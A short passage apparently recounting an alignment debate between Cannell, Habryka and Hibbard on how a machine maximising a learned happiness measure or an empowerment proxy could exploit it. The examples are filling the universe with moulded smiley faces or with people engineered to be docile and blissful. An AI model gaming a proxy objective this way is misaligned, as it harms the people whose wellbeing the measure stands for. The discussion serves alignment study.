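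A machine trying to maximise a learned measure of happiness would produce smiley faces only if its recogniser counted a moulded face as a happy person, and a recogniser trained on a wide range of examples may not. Cannell thought it more realistic that a machine with a crude measure of happiness would fill the universe with people engineered to be docile, stupid and as blissful as possible. This is close to the error that Hibbard acknowledged in 2012, and excluding every moulded face would not prevent it. Cannell expected empowerment, his preferred goal, to stay close to what people want even under heavy optimisation pressure, because almost everyone benefits from being more able to pursue their aims. Habryka doubted that it would. Cannell granted that engineers would have to use some approximation of empowerment, which a machine might also learn to exploit.
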